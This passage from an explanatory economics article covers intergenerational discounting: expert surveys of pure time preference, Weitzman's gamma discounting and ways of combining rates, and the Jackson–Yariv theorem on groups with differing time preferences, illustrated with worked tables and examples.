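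They agreed much less about ρ. A quarter of those who answered gave zero, and 38% gave 0.1% or less, but a minority gave much higher figures, which raised the mean to more than twice the median. Wellbeing a century from now counts 61% as much as wellbeing today at the median ρ, 33% at the mean and 0.05% at the highest answer. In 2014 the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had described "a broad consensus" for a ρ of zero or close to it, which Drupp and colleagues could not confirm.

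### Why most answers don't fit the Ramsey rule

Drupp and colleagues used the Ramsey rule to calculate a discount rate from each economist's answers for ρ, η and growth, then compared it with the rate that economist recommended. The two rates matched for only 36 people, about one in five. On average, the calculated rate was 1.2 percentage points higher than the recommended one.

This mismatch doesn't show up in the medians. Putting the median answers into the rule gives 0.5% + 1 × 1.6% = 2.1%, almost exactly the median recommendation, but the median ρ, η and growth forecast mostly came from different people.

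Many economists explained in comments why they had departed from the rule. Some recommended a lower rate because growth is uncertain. Future people might be poor, so a cautious government would set more aside for them. A common extension of the rule subtracts ½ × η × (η + 1) × σ², where σ measures how much growth varies from year to year. With an η of 1 and a σ of 3.6%, a value from the research literature, this lowers the discount rate by only 0.13 percentage points. Closing a gap of 1.2 percentage points would take a σ of about 11%, far above the usual estimates. Most of the economists who went below the rule must therefore have had other reasons, such as the chance of an economic collapse.

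Twenty economists pointed out that if people become richer while forests and clean rivers become scarcer, those that remain will be worth more, which is a reason to discount environmental benefits at a lower rate. They recommended rates about one percentage point lower than the other economists did.

Some economists recommended rates above the one the rule gives, often because the government could invest the money elsewhere. If it could earn 4% a year on other investments, they saw little reason to fund a project that returns 2%. Recommended rates followed the economists' interest rate forecasts more closely than their views on ρ. An economist whose forecast was one percentage point higher recommended a rate about half a point higher, while one whose ρ was a point higher recommended a rate only a third of a point higher.

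Most respondents (80%) thought the rate should reflect both justice towards future generations and market returns. Asked to divide 100% between the two, the median economist gave justice 70%. The pattern in the answers implies that someone who cared only about market returns would recommend a rate two percentage points higher than someone who cared only about justice.

### The same questions for philosophers

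Much of the disagreement about ρ is ethical, and economists have no special training in ethics. Nesje, Drupp and colleagues (2023), in *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*, therefore sent the same questions to philosophers. They identified 46 who had written about discounting, and 29 took part between October 2016 and April 2017. Of these, 28 wrote comments, but only 15 gave any numbers. Fourteen answered the question about ρ, 11 recommended a social discount rate and 10 gave a value for η.

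Zero was the most common ρ in both professions, chosen by 64% of the philosophers who answered and 25% of the economists. These shares come from *Philosophers and Economists Can Agree on the Intergenerational Discount Rate*, an earlier version of the paper by Nesje, Drupp and colleagues. The 64% represents nine people, and it would have been 50% if two of them had answered differently. The nine were also less than a third of the philosophers who took part, many of whom distrusted reducing the problem to a few parameters.

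Despite this difference over ρ, the two groups recommended nearly the same overall rate. The mean was 2.27% in both, and the median was 2.4% for philosophers and 2% for economists. All but one of the philosophers who gave a range were comfortable with 2%.

The Ramsey rule offers one explanation. Someone who cares strongly about equality between generations has a reason to set ρ at zero, but also to choose a high η, which raises the discount rate in a growing economy and so offsets the low ρ.

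Among the ten philosophers who answered both questions, the median ρ was 0.075% and the median η was 1.25. With growth of 1.6%, these medians give a discount rate of 0.075% + 1.25 × 1.6%, or about 2.1%, the same as the economists' medians give. Three of the ten chose a ρ of zero and an η of 2, which implies a discount rate of 3.2% at the same growth rate. Despite their ρ of zero, these three would discount money more than the median economist would.

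This explanation relies on the medians of a very small group. The mean η was 1.4 in both professions, and the difference between their answers was not statistically significant. Market interest rates may also have played a part. Half of the philosophers recommended a rate equal to their own forecast of the risk-free interest rate, compared with 27% of economists. That is surprising, because the philosophers gave justice more weight than the economists did (79% on average, against 62%). Perhaps some of them did not feel able to work out a rate from ethical principles and used the forecast they had already written down.

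The agreement carries over to climate policy. Nesje and colleagues put the median answers into an updated version of DICE, Nordhaus's model of the economy and the climate. The resulting social cost of carbon for 2020 was $219 per tonne of carbon dioxide with the philosophers' medians and $227 with the economists'. But no philosopher held the median combination of ρ and η. When the researchers ran the model separately for each expert and took the median result, the two professions' figures were still close but only about half as high, at $112 for philosophers and $130 for economists.

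### What the experts meant by their numbers

Many of the philosophers and economists explained their answers in writing, and their comments show that people who gave the same number could mean different things by it. One philosopher rejected pure time discounting altogether, writing that time has no moral significance in itself. Another thought it acceptable, and often required, to care more about people who are "nearer and dearer", and wanted ρ to fall to zero, or nearly zero, over a few generations. A third wanted 0% for wrongful harm to future generations, such as climate damage, and 3% for everything else, so no single figure can express their view.

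Several of those who gave a positive ρ did not think that later wellbeing matters less. One economist suggested about 0.2% to allow for the risk of catastrophe. Another chose 1% as an admittedly crude way of putting less weight on very long-run forecasts. One philosopher gave an estimate of the time preference implied by people's behaviour, but wrote elsewhere in the survey that distance in time alone does not justify a discount. If ρ covers only discounting for time alone, some of these answers should count as zeros, and the 25% and 64% shares of zeros are too low.

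Differences between the economists who replied and those who didn't may have had the opposite effect. Economists who answered the first email gave a mean ρ of 0.73%, while those who needed a reminder gave 1.27%. Drupp and colleagues later contacted a random group of people who had not replied, and the 12 who then gave a figure averaged 1.46%. Economists keen to answer a survey about discounting may be more likely to have firm views about fairness to future generations. If so, the true share of zeros among all 627 would be below 25%.

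The respondents were also a narrow group. Of the economists who gave numbers, 16 were women, and 89 worked in Europe, 80 in the Americas and only 14 elsewhere. The survey probably left out many economists from poorer countries because its search covered only leading journals. Location matters because the economists in Europe recommended 1.9% on average and the others 2.6%.

The experts were recommending a rate for society, which need not reflect their own impatience, so even a perfectly representative group of experts would not tell us how patient people are. One economist considered a ρ of about 1% plausible for an individual, but saw strong reasons for a rate of zero or close to it for society.

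### More recent evidence

Gollier and colleagues surveyed a much broader group of economists in February and March 2021. They invited 5,392 people from the top 10% of a worldwide ranking based on research output, and 948 replied. Most were not specialists, and the average self-rated familiarity with social discounting was 3.9 out of 10.

About three-quarters of the economists wanted governments to adjust the discount rate to each project's risk, and those who did recommended an average of 3.4% for railways, 2.8% for hospitals and 2.3% for climate damage. The climate figure is well below the 4% in Weitzman's survey two decades earlier, although interest rates and growth expectations also fell during that time. The average estimate of the risk-free interest rate was 2.3%, the same as the mean recommendation in the 2014 survey, but the estimate was for a 10-year period.

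Gollier and colleagues did not ask about ρ, so the 2014 and 2016–17 surveys remain the main evidence on how many experts choose zero. Newer work still relies on them. *Meta-emulation* (2025) compares the experts' values of ρ with those that researchers have used to estimate the social cost of carbon. The published estimates assume more impatience than either group recommended. At the median, this lowers the estimated cost by $21 per tonne of carbon (about $6 per tonne of carbon dioxide) compared with the economists' values, and by $56 (about $15) compared with the philosophers'.

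According to *Credible Discourse on Climate Policy* (2026), the debate over which discount rate to use remains unresolved despite the surveys, and some economists now evaluate climate policies across the whole range of published rates instead of choosing one.

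## Combining many discount rates into one

A government that wants to reflect everyone's view of the future has to turn thousands of discount rates into one set of weights for future years. It can average the rates, which is the obvious method, or average the discount factors, as economists who follow Martin Weitzman do. The two methods give similar results over a few decades but enormously different ones over centuries.

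### Ten people, two averages

Suppose one person in a group of ten has a discount rate of 0% and the other nine have 3%, so the average rate is 2.7%. These are logarithmic rates, so at a rate r, a benefit t years away has a weight of e^(−rt). At 2.7%, a benefit 100 years away keeps 6.7% of its value.

The other method averages people's weights for that year. The patient person gives the benefit a weight of 1 and the others give it about 0.05 each, so the average is 0.145, more than twice the weight from the first method.

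| Years ahead | Weight at the average rate | Average of the ten weights | Combined rate in that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.7% |
| 50 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 2.0% |
| 100 | 0.067 | 0.145 | 0.9% |
| 200 | 0.0045 | 0.102 | 0.07% |
| 300 | 0.0003 | 0.100 | 0.003% |

The last column is the certainty-equivalent rate, the single rate, changing over time, that reproduces the average of the ten weights. It starts at 2.7%, the same as the average rate, and then falls towards zero. The average weight never drops below 0.1, because the patient person always contributes a tenth of a full weight. (Some economists quote the average rate up to a given year instead of the rate in that year. For year 100 that figure is 1.9%, and it describes exactly the same weights.)

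If one person in ten values £1,000 in 200 years at £1,000 today and the other nine value it at £2.48, the average value is about £102. Averaging their discount rates first, and then applying that average rate to the £1,000, gives £4.52.

Averaging the rates is equivalent to multiplying the ten weights together and taking the tenth root, so a single tiny weight can make the result tiny. If one of the nine people at 3% moves to 100%, the average rate rises to 12.4%, and the weight at 100 years falls from 0.067 to 0.000004. The average of the weights barely changes, from 0.145 to 0.140. Neither method is neutral, because one very impatient person can push the weight on the far future close to zero when rates are averaged, and one very patient person can keep it well above zero when weights are averaged.

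### Why the patient dominate the far future

Weitzman (1998) proved the general result in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, a paper about uncertain interest rates, not people's preferences. A century from now, interest rates could be high because some unimagined technology has made investment hugely productive, or low because growth has disappointed in a crowded and polluted world. Weitzman argued that, when nobody knows which will happen, we should average the discount factors of the possible futures. In his 2001 survey of economists, he applied the same arithmetic, using each economist's answer in place of a possible future.

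The combined rate in any year is an average of the individual rates, each weighted by that person's share of the total weight the group still gives to that year. In the example, the patient person starts with 10% of the total. The others' weights shrink by 3% a year while the patient person's stays at 1, so the patient person's share reaches half after 73 years, 69% after 100 and 98% after 200. The combined rate at year 100 is therefore 31% of 3%, or about 0.9%.

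Weitzman's proof also shows how fast the combined rate declines. Each year it falls by the variance of the individual rates, weighted by those shifting shares. If everyone agrees, the variance is zero and the rate stays constant. Any disagreement makes it fall towards the lowest rate in the group. A smaller patient minority only delays this. If one person in 1,000 has a rate of 0% and the rest have 3%, that person accounts for half of the combined weight after 230 years.

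Weitzman thought this matched how people feel about the distant future. At a constant 2.7%, a catastrophe in 400 years matters one-fifteenth as much as the same one in 300 years, and he believed almost nobody feels that way. With the averaged weights, the two catastrophes matter almost equally.

Impatient people can lose from this method because they pay the cost of a project today. A common defence overlooks this cost, arguing that they lose little when the group overrules them about the distant future, since they hardly care about it. Suppose a project costs each of ten people £50 now and returns £1,000 to each person's descendants in 200 years. The average valuation of the return is £102, so the group goes ahead, although nine of the ten value it at £2.48. A falling rate also leads to time inconsistency, meaning the group may later reject a plan it once approved.

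Governments have adopted the idea anyway. By 2014 the official guidance in Britain, France, Norway and Denmark used lower discount rates for more distant effects.

### Weitzman's gamma formula

Weitzman noticed that a chart of the economists' 2,160 answers looked like a gamma distribution, a curve that covers only positive numbers and has a long tail to the right. The average discount factor has a simple formula when the answers follow that curve, though he could also have averaged the economists' discount factors directly.

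1. Let x be an economist's discount rate. The gamma curve for the share of economists at each rate is f(x) = β^α x^(α−1) e^(−βx) / Γ(α). The numbers α and β set its shape and scale, and Γ(α) is a constant that makes the total area 1. The mean rate is α/β and the variance is α/β².
2. An economist with rate x gives year t a weight of e^(−xt). Averaging over all economists gives A(t) = ∫ e^(−xt) f(x) dx = [β^α / Γ(α)] ∫ x^(α−1) e^(−(β+t)x) dx, with x running from zero to infinity.
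3. The integral that remains looks like a gamma curve with β + t in place of β. Since the area under every gamma curve is 1, the integral must equal Γ(α) / (β + t)^α.
4. Γ(α) cancels, leaving A(t) = (β / (β + t))^α.
5. The combined rate is the speed at which this weight shrinks, −A′(t)/A(t), which gives

r(t) = α / (β + t)

The rate starts at the mean, α/β, and halves after β years. Because β equals the mean divided by the variance, more disagreement makes β smaller and the rate fall faster. For the economists Weitzman surveyed, α is about 1.78 and β about 45.1, so the rate halves in about 45 years.

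| Years ahead | Combined rate | Combined weight | Weight at a constant 3.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.9% | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 1.9% | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 1.2% | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 200 | 0.7% | 0.05 | 0.0004 |
| 300 | 0.5% | 0.03 | 0.000007 |

The later rows depend on the left end of the curve, which represents the most patient economists. Freeman and Groom fitted a gamma curve to only the answers above zero in the same survey and got an α of 2.54 and a β of 63.08. Their starting rate is almost the same, at 4.0%, but their weight at 100 years is 0.09 instead of 0.12.

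The result depends heavily on the type of curve. If the answers followed a bell curve with the same mean and variance, the combined rate would fall in a straight line, reach zero after 45 years and then turn negative. This happens because a bell curve always includes some people with negative rates, and these most patient people have the most influence on the combined rate in the long run.

Weitzman's survey contained negative answers, down to −3%. Someone with that rate gives a benefit 300 years away a weight of about 8,100, compared with 1 for the same benefit today. Even if only one of the 2,160 economists gave that answer, it would push the average weight above 3.7. The gamma curve avoids this only by assuming that nobody has a rate below zero.

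### A share of people with a rate of zero

The gamma curve has nobody at exactly zero either, so its combined weight eventually shrinks to nothing. Suppose instead that a share z of people do not discount at all, and that the rest follow a gamma curve. The zero-discounters give every year a weight of 1, while the average weight among the others is (β / (β + t))^α. The average for the whole group is

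D(t) = z + (1 − z) × (β / (β + t))^α

The second part shrinks towards zero but z stays the same, so the combined weight never falls below z, the share of zero-discounters. In the group of ten, z was 0.1.

Jinchi Dong, Richard Tol and Fangzhi Wang use a different formula in *The Weitzman premium on the social cost of carbon*. They multiply the gamma rate by the share of people who do discount:

r(t) = (1 − z) × α / (β + t)

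This formula averages the two groups' discount rates, which are 0% for the zero-discounters and α/(β + t) for everyone else. It is correct in year zero, when the zero-discounters account for exactly a share z of the total weight. After that their share grows, but the formula keeps it at z. The resulting weight is (β / (β + t)) raised to the power α(1 − z), which falls toward zero over time.

For the Global Preference Survey, Dong and his co-authors put z at 0.05, α at 2.94 and β at 39.3. The table compares their formula with the average of the weights and with a single gamma curve they fitted to everyone (α = 2.39, β = 33.8).

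| Years ahead | One gamma curve for everyone | Zero share, averaging rates | Zero share, averaging weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.114 | 0.101 | 0.135 |
| 100 | 0.037 | 0.029 | 0.073 |
| 200 | 0.010 | 0.006 | 0.055 |
| 300 | 0.004 | 0.0024 | 0.052 |

Dong and colleagues report that allowing for zero-discounters lowers the social cost of carbon from $22.6 to $20.9 per tonne of carbon. They attribute this to the remaining 95%, whose discount rate starts higher (7.5% instead of 7.1%) and declines more slowly once the zeros are grouped separately. Both points are true, but the zero-discounters' own weight should more than offset them, and the shortcut leaves out most of that weight. When we average the weights, a separate group of zeros raises the value of everything more than about 20 years away, so the social cost of carbon should go up.

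The mistake does not affect the paper's main results. For those, the three economists calculate a cost of carbon for each respondent from that person's own imputed preferences and then average the costs, so each zero-discounter keeps full weight at every date. Countries with more zero-discounters therefore have a higher cost of carbon, the opposite of what the remark suggests.

With a floor of 5%, eight billion deaths, however many centuries away, would count for at least as much as 400 million deaths today. If the true share of zero-discounters were 1%, that minimum would be 80 million. Nobody in the Global Preference Survey could state a rate of zero, so the 5% comes entirely from the imputation.

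A quarter of the economists in the 2014 survey of discounting specialists gave a ρ of zero, so if we average the weights that all the respondents put on future wellbeing, the combined weight never falls below 0.25. The combined weight on money may have no such floor, because people with a ρ of zero usually still discount money when they expect growth. A floor on money requires people whose whole Ramsey rate is zero, which in a growing economy means that η is zero as well.

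People differ in both ρ and η, and Dong and colleagues tried to extend the gamma formula to cover this. If the two are unrelated, the combined rate is the sum of two falling terms, one for ρ and one for η times growth. But in their imputed data, people with a high ρ tend to have a high η, so more people have very high or very low overall rates. When the formula accounts for this link, the discount rate turns negative well before 2100 and the cost of carbon is infinite. That was one reason they gave up on formulas and did the calculation person by person.

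### Disagreement about facts and disagreement about values

The economists Weitzman surveyed may have been giving ethical views or forecasting interest rates. Freeman and Groom show that if they were forecasting, the combined rate should fall much more slowly.

With forecasts, we should still average discount factors, but over the plausible values of the true number, which span a much narrower range than the answers do. The relevant spread is the standard error of the average, not the standard deviation of the answers.

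For independent and unbiased estimates, Freeman and Groom give the average rate up to year H as

R(H) = mean answer − ½ × σ² × H / n

where σ is the standard deviation of the answers and n is the number of people. In Weitzman's survey σ is about 3 percentage points and n is 2,160. Over 400 years the correction comes to less than a hundredth of a percentage point, so the rate is practically constant at about 4%.

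Economists' estimates are not independent, since economists read the same papers and make some of the same mistakes. Weitzman didn't ask how they reached their answers, so nobody can measure the overlap. Freeman and Groom tried a range of assumptions about it. Under the most cautious one, the 2,160 answers contain only as much information as 12 independent ones. Even then, the average rate over 400 years is still 72% of the short-term rate, compared with 32% under gamma discounting.

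They then applied both versions to some long-term costs and benefits:

| Present value of | Answers as forecasts (12 independent) | Answers as ethical views (gamma) |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits of phase 1 of Britain's High Speed 2 railway | £12.9 billion | £21.0 billion |
| Decommissioning 19 closed British nuclear power stations | £37.6 billion | £45.0 billion |
| The same decommissioning, 50 years later | £4.9 billion | £13.4 billion |
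| Costs at ages 41–65 of a girl's obesity at 14 | $13,560 | $20,767 |

The interpretation matters more when the costs and benefits arrive later. The cost of carbon, which depends on damage over centuries, is three times as high under the ethical interpretation.

Real answers usually mix ethical judgments with forecasts. Two economists with the same ρ and η could recommend 2% and 4% because one expects growth of 1% and the other expects 3%. They disagree only about growth, and in time they will find out who was right. Freeman and Groom therefore recommend a mixed approach even for ethical surveys, pooling the forecasts within the answers as forecasts. This makes the combined rate fall more slowly than in Weitzman's version. The method requires separate answers about ρ, η and growth, which the 2014 survey collected and Weitzman's did not.

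The same logic applies to mistakes in survey answers. Suppose everyone in a country has a true rate of 3%, but hurried and confused answers spread the recorded rates evenly between 0% and 6%. The average recorded rate is still 3%, but the average weight at 100 years is 0.17, more than three times the true weight of 0.05. The errors don't cancel out because the people wrongly recorded as patient account for most of the average weight in the far future.

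This is a serious problem for surveys of the public. Enke and colleagues found that people often change their answers when researchers repeat a question. A researcher who averages weights across such answers will treat part of that noise as concern for the distant future.

### What justifies averaging the weights?

There is a simple argument for averaging the weights that different values of ρ give to each future year. Suppose ten people agree about how much wellbeing each year will contain and disagree only about ρ. If we add up their ten valuations of the whole future, we count each year's wellbeing ten times, with ten different weights. The total equals ten times a single valuation that uses the average weight for each year. So anyone who thinks a group's valuation should be the sum of its members' valuations is committed to averaging the weights.

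*Choosing the Future* (Millner and Heal, 2021) develops this approach and finds a similar pattern for η. If consumption keeps growing, the combined η gives increasing weight to the people with the lowest η, because they discount the gains of richer descendants least. If consumption shrinks, it gives increasing weight to those with the highest.

The argument leaves open how much weight each person's valuation should get. Zero-discounters make this hard to settle because they place infinite value on a constant stream of wellbeing that never ends. In one calculation, Millner and Heal weight each person in proportion to ρ, so that everyone's valuation of a constant stream contributes equally. If one person has a ρ of 0.1% and nine have 3%, equal starting weights give the patient person half of the combined weight after 76 years. Under the proportional rule, this person starts with 0.4% of the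 weight and takes 193 years to reach half. Taken literally, the rule gives no weight to someone with a ρ of exactly zero.

Another defence has the same difficulty. Freeman and Groom describe a model by Elyès Jouini, Jean-Michel Marin and Clotilde Napp in which people with different preferences trade with one another. Impatient people sell their claims on later consumption to consume more now. After a century or two, patient people own most of what remains, and their preferences determine the price of anything later still. This is a concrete reason for patient people's preferences to dominate the far future. But a person's influence in this model is proportional to their wealth multiplied by ρ, and Weitzman's equal weighting holds only if that product is the same for everyone. A person with a ρ of zero would spread a limited fortune over an unlimited future, consume practically nothing in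 any year, and have no influence on prices.

The original version of the argument, about uncertain interest rates, is weaker. *Gamma discounters are short-termist* (Gollier, 2016) shows that no standard social preference, meaning one that maximises expected discounted wellbeing, supports the method in general. Particular assumptions can still justify it, but a government that uses it should be able to state them.

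### Planners who might change their minds

All these methods need someone outside the group to do the averaging. Millner (2020), in *Nondogmatic Social Discounting*, drops this requirement and asks what happens if each planner keeps a personal view of the right discount rate but accepts that this view may change.

An earlier version of the paper, Millner, in *Non-paternalistic social discounting*, has an example with two planners, where the doubt concerns other people's views instead of one's own future views. The mathematics is the same. Suppose Anna has a ρ of about 0.1% and Ben has a ρ of about 3%. Each year both of them value the future as follows:

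- Anna's valuation = wellbeing this year + 0.999 × (next year's expected valuation)
- Ben's valuation = wellbeing this year + 0.97 × (next year's expected valuation)

Next year's expected valuation allows for Anna and Ben changing their minds. Each keeps their present view with probability x and otherwise adopts the other's.

If x is 1, neither of them ever expects to change, and they disagree about every future year. If x is anything less, they end up with the same rate for the distant future. That rate is about 1.6% when x is 0.5 and about 1.2% when x is 0.975, which means a change of mind about once every 40 years.

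They agree in the long run because each cares about the distant future only through their own future views. Anna's concern for the year 2226 depends on what she will think next year, which depends on what she will think the year after, and so on through 200 future selves. Each step mixes in a little of the other view, and after enough steps her starting view no longer affects the rate at which her weights shrink. The same happens to Ben, who starts with the other view.

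The long-run rate is generally a compromise among the group's rates, whereas Weitzman's method gives the lowest one. The shared rate gets close to Anna's 0.1% only as the chance of changing one's mind approaches zero. So planners who are more open to other views can discount the far future more than planners who are almost certain of their own.

Giving some weight to other people's views can also greatly reduce disagreement about the long term. Millner took the values of ρ and η from 173 economists in the 2014 survey and assumed that, in every future year, each gave 90% of the weight to their own view and split the rest among the others. For benefits more than 50 years away, the range of recommended discount rates shrank to less than an eighth of its original width. Jaakkola and Millner (2022), in *Nondogmatic Climate Policy*, found that a change of mind once every 40 years narrows the range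 of carbon costs about fivefold.

Millner's planners must respect views they might later hold, even ones they now think are wrong. Whether planners should do so is a separate question. Someone convinced that wellbeing matters equally whenever it occurs may see a later change of mind as a mistake to guard against, much as someone who has quit smoking does not plan around the chance of starting again. The model also excludes a ρ of exactly zero over an endless future, though it allows a tiny positive ρ.

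The calibration also assumes that the economists had not already allowed for such doubts in their answers. If an economist privately favoured a ρ of zero but wrote 0.5% out of respect for colleagues who disagreed, the model would moderate that answer a second time.

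## Groups that disagree about the future and must decide together

Averaging discount factors produces a falling discount rate, which can make a group abandon its own plans even if every member would stick to a plan when deciding alone.

*Collective Dynamic Choice* (Jackson and Yariv, 2011) illustrates this with a couple, Constantine and Patience, whose discount factors are 0.5 and 0.8 per date. They can have 10 units of wellbeing each at date 1 or 15 each at date 2, and they choose the option with the higher combined discounted value.

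| When they decide | 10 each at date 1 | 15 each at date 2 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date 0 | 10 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 13 | 15 × (0.25 + 0.64) = 13.35 | Wait |
| Date 1 | 10 × (1 + 1) = 20 | 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5 | Don't wait |

Constantine prefers the 10 units at both dates, and Patience prefers the 15. Only the couple changes its mind.

At date 0, both benefits are in the future, and Constantine discounts them more than Patience does. She accounts for 62% of the couple's combined weight on date 1 and 72% of their weight on date 2, so her view prevails. When date 1 arrives, both of them give it full weight, and Constantine has an equal say again. The effect is fairly small here, since the couple reverses its decision only if the later benefit is between about 14.6 and 15.4 units.

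### The impossibility theorem

Jackson and Yariv proved that the problem is general. Their theorem, published in *Collective dynamic choice* (2015), applies under these conditions:

- Everyone experiences the same stream of benefits, as people do with a public park or the climate.
- Each member has a constant discount rate, and the members' rates differ.
- The group gives every plan a score, which changes smoothly as the plan changes.
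- If every member prefers one plan to another, so does the group.
- The group ranks two plans the same way whenever they start.

A group can meet all of these conditions only if its ranking is the same as one member's. Jackson and Yariv call this member a dictator. In a survey of this research, *Collective Choice with Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, Pakhnin (2021) notes that the word usually means someone who gets their way whatever the others want. Here it also covers the median member of a group that always adopts the median view, even though that member could be a different person if the members' views changed.

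The proof builds on the economist Tjalling Koopmans's 1960 result that a ranking of this kind must use one constant discount factor. Suppose Constantine and Patience settle on 0.65, halfway between their own factors, and that a change to their plans would give each of them 33 more units of wellbeing at date 0, 104 fewer at date 1 and 80 more at date 2.

| Discount factor | Date 0 | Date 1 | Date 2 | Total |
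|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constantine, 0.5 | +33 | −52 | +20 | +1 |
| Patience, 0.8 | +33 | −83.2 | +51.2 | +1 |
| The couple, 0.65 | +33 | −67.6 | +33.8 | −0.8 |

Both of them want the change, but the couple rejects it, which violates the unanimity condition. Constantine likes the early gain and Patience likes the late one, but someone with a discount factor between theirs is put off by the loss in the middle. Jackson and Yariv show how to construct a change like this for any compromise between the members' factors. If the group's factor is higher or lower than everyone's, the construction is simpler, because all the members want to move benefits in the same direction and the group doesn't. The group's factor therefore has to be one of its members' factors.

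The argument applies only when there are at least three dates. With two, the couple could use the average factor of 0.65 without ever overruling a unanimous preference.

Researchers can also mistake a group's falling combined rate for hyperbolic discounting by individuals. If people's yearly discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, their average weight on a benefit t years away is 1/(1 + t), a hyperbolic curve, even though each person discounts at a constant rate.

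### Groups in the laboratory and in the field

To see how people handle such conflicts, Jackson and Yariv (2014, *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*) asked 60 participants at a laboratory in Los Angeles to make decisions for groups of three. Each participant made 38 choices between two sets of payments. After each choice, the computer randomly paired participants and paid each one what their partner had chosen for one of the three group members.

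Nobody actually had to wait. The researchers wanted group members with known, constant discount factors, so they simulated time with exchange rates. A member with a factor of 0.9 received 1 cent for each token paid "now", 0.9 cents for each token one date later and 0.81 cents for each token two dates later. Here are two of the choices, with the resulting payments in cents:

| Option | Member with factor 0.2 | Member with factor 0.9 | Third member | Total |
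|---|---|---|---|---|
| 105 tokens now | 105 | 105 | 80 | 290 |
| 160 tokens one date later | 32 | 144 | 80 | 256 |
| 105 tokens one date later | 21 | 95 | 80 | 196 |
| 160 tokens two dates later | 6 | 130 | 80 | 216 |

More than a third of participants chose 105 tokens over 160 in the first pair and 160 over 105 in the second, as anyone who wants only the highest total would. Over three such pairs of choices, 75% of participants were present-biased, only one participant was consistent, and the rest showed the opposite bias or a mixture. About a third acted as if only the total mattered, while the others also disliked unequal payments.

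Millner and Heal (2018) object in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice* that this experiment doesn't test time consistency. A proper test would ask a planner to choose, then ask again after some time had passed. The participants made one-off choices, so the experiment only shows that their ranking of two plans depended on how far away the plans were. The objection is fair, but it doesn't undermine the finding that most people give the impatient more say over the near future than over the distant future.

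In a field experiment in Pakistan, Chaudhry and Hussain (2024, *Fickle groups*) asked 425 female community health workers to divide household visits between two workdays a week apart. The workers decided both alone and in randomly formed pairs. They made their decisions a week before the first workday and again on the day itself, and the researchers picked one decision at random to be carried out.

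Workers deciding alone assigned about 9% fewer visits to the first workday when they chose on that day than when they chose a week earlier, and pairs assigned 13% fewer. A pair's present bias depended mostly on that of the more present-biased partner, but it also varied with the gap between the partners' discount rates and with their bargaining power.

The result fits the theory, since pairs were less consistent than individuals and disagreement seemed to matter. But the theorem is about people who are consistent on their own, and these workers weren't. The extra four points could come from combining different discount rates or from the more impulsive partner getting her way. Earlier studies, which used money and existing couples, found that groups were less present-biased than individuals.

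### Counting from a fixed date

Millner and Heal argue that Jackson and Yariv's last condition combines two demands. The first is that a group should carry out its plans unless it learns something new. The second, which they call time invariance, is that it should judge the future the same way at every date, as if starting afresh. A person with a constant discount rate meets both automatically, but a group whose members have different rates can meet only one unless it follows a single member.

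A group that wants to carry out its plans can keep discounting from the date it made them. At date 1, Constantine and Patience would use the weights they gave that date at the start, 0.5 for him and 0.8 for her. Waiting would still be worth 13.35, compared with 13 for not waiting, so they would wait.

Constantine's influence therefore shrinks over time. If he and Patience start as equals, he has 38% of the say at date 1 and less than 1% at date 10. Millner and Heal show that this is equivalent to keeping both people's weights constant but counting the wellbeing they have already had. Constantine gets less say later because he has already had more of what he wanted.

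They find this fair in some cases. In their example, the twins Ada and Bertha inherit a fortune at 60, and a planner gives each half. Ten years later, Ada has spent most of her share and Bertha has saved most of hers. A planner who judges the situation afresh would take some of Bertha's savings and give them to Ada. Most people would probably say that Ada has had her share, so the planner should judge from the day of the inheritance.

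Households may behave this way too. Millner and Heal cite a study by Abi Adams and colleagues of what families buy. The data are clearly inconsistent with a model in which a household uses one discount rate and constant weights, but often consistent with one in which the members' weights shift over time as the fixed-date rule requires.

The case for a fixed date is weaker when the group's members change. Millner and Heal imagine a country that finds enough oil to last for generations. In each period, the living decide how much to extract, and some care more than others about later generations. A fixed-date rule would give impatient citizens in 2126 almost no say because their great-grandparents chose 2026 as the starting date. Each generation is more likely to start afresh, so Millner and Heal think time invariance describes such decisions better, though they don't claim it is the right rule.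 If they are correct, we should expect governments to keep revising long-term plans even when nobody's values have changed.

Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, study how to find the plan with the highest combined value. In their example, Alice and Bob own a hotel that earns each of them $3 million a year. They can renovate it once, giving up that year's earnings and paying $1 million each, and then earn $6 million each in every later year. Alice, whose yearly discount factor is 2/3, would renovate immediately, while Bob, whose factor is 1/3, never would.

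| When they renovate | Value to Alice ($ million) | Value to Bob ($ million) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 11.0 | 2.0 | 13.0 |
| After 1 year | 10.3 | 3.7 | 14.0 |
| After 2 years | 9.9 | 4.2 | 14.1 |
| After 3 years | 9.6 | 4.4 | 14.0 |
| Never | 9.0 | 4.5 | 13.5 |

The best joint plan is to wait exactly two years. But if they repeat the calculation from scratch every year, they always decide to wait two more years and never renovate, which is worse for the pair than renovating after one, two or three years. To carry out the best plan, they must keep track of how long ago they made it.

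Bahmani and colleagues prove that this holds more widely. A rule that looks only at the current situation can miss the best total, and finding the best such rule is NP-hard, so no known method solves large cases quickly. If the plan can also depend on how much time has passed, computers can find the best one efficiently, provided the members' discount factors aren't too close together. After enough time, the best plan follows the most patient member and uses the others' preferences only to break ties.

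### Giving each person their share at a different time

People who disagree about timing can often trade, as in the earlier model by Jouini, Marin and Napp. Suppose Constantine and Patience each own half of an income that stays the same forever, and both have an η of 1. If they can trade freely, he buys some of her early income with some of his later income.

| Date | Constantine's share of consumption | Patience's share |
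|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71% | 29% |
| 2 | 49% | 51% |
| 5 | 19% | 81% |
| 10 | 2% | 98% |

Both prefer this to an equal split at every date, or they wouldn't have traded. Pakhnin describes a general version by Christian Gollier and Richard Zeckhauser (2005), in which the group's discount rate is an average of the members' rates, weighted towards the people who least mind fluctuations in their consumption. As with averaged weights, the group's rate usually falls towards that of its most patient members.

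The drawback is that the impatient end up with practically nothing. Pakhnin says that in any efficient arrangement, everyone but the most patient eventually starves. This happens even when the difference in patience is slight. Constantine agreed to these terms, but if the dates stand for generations, the loss falls on his descendants, who did not agree to them.

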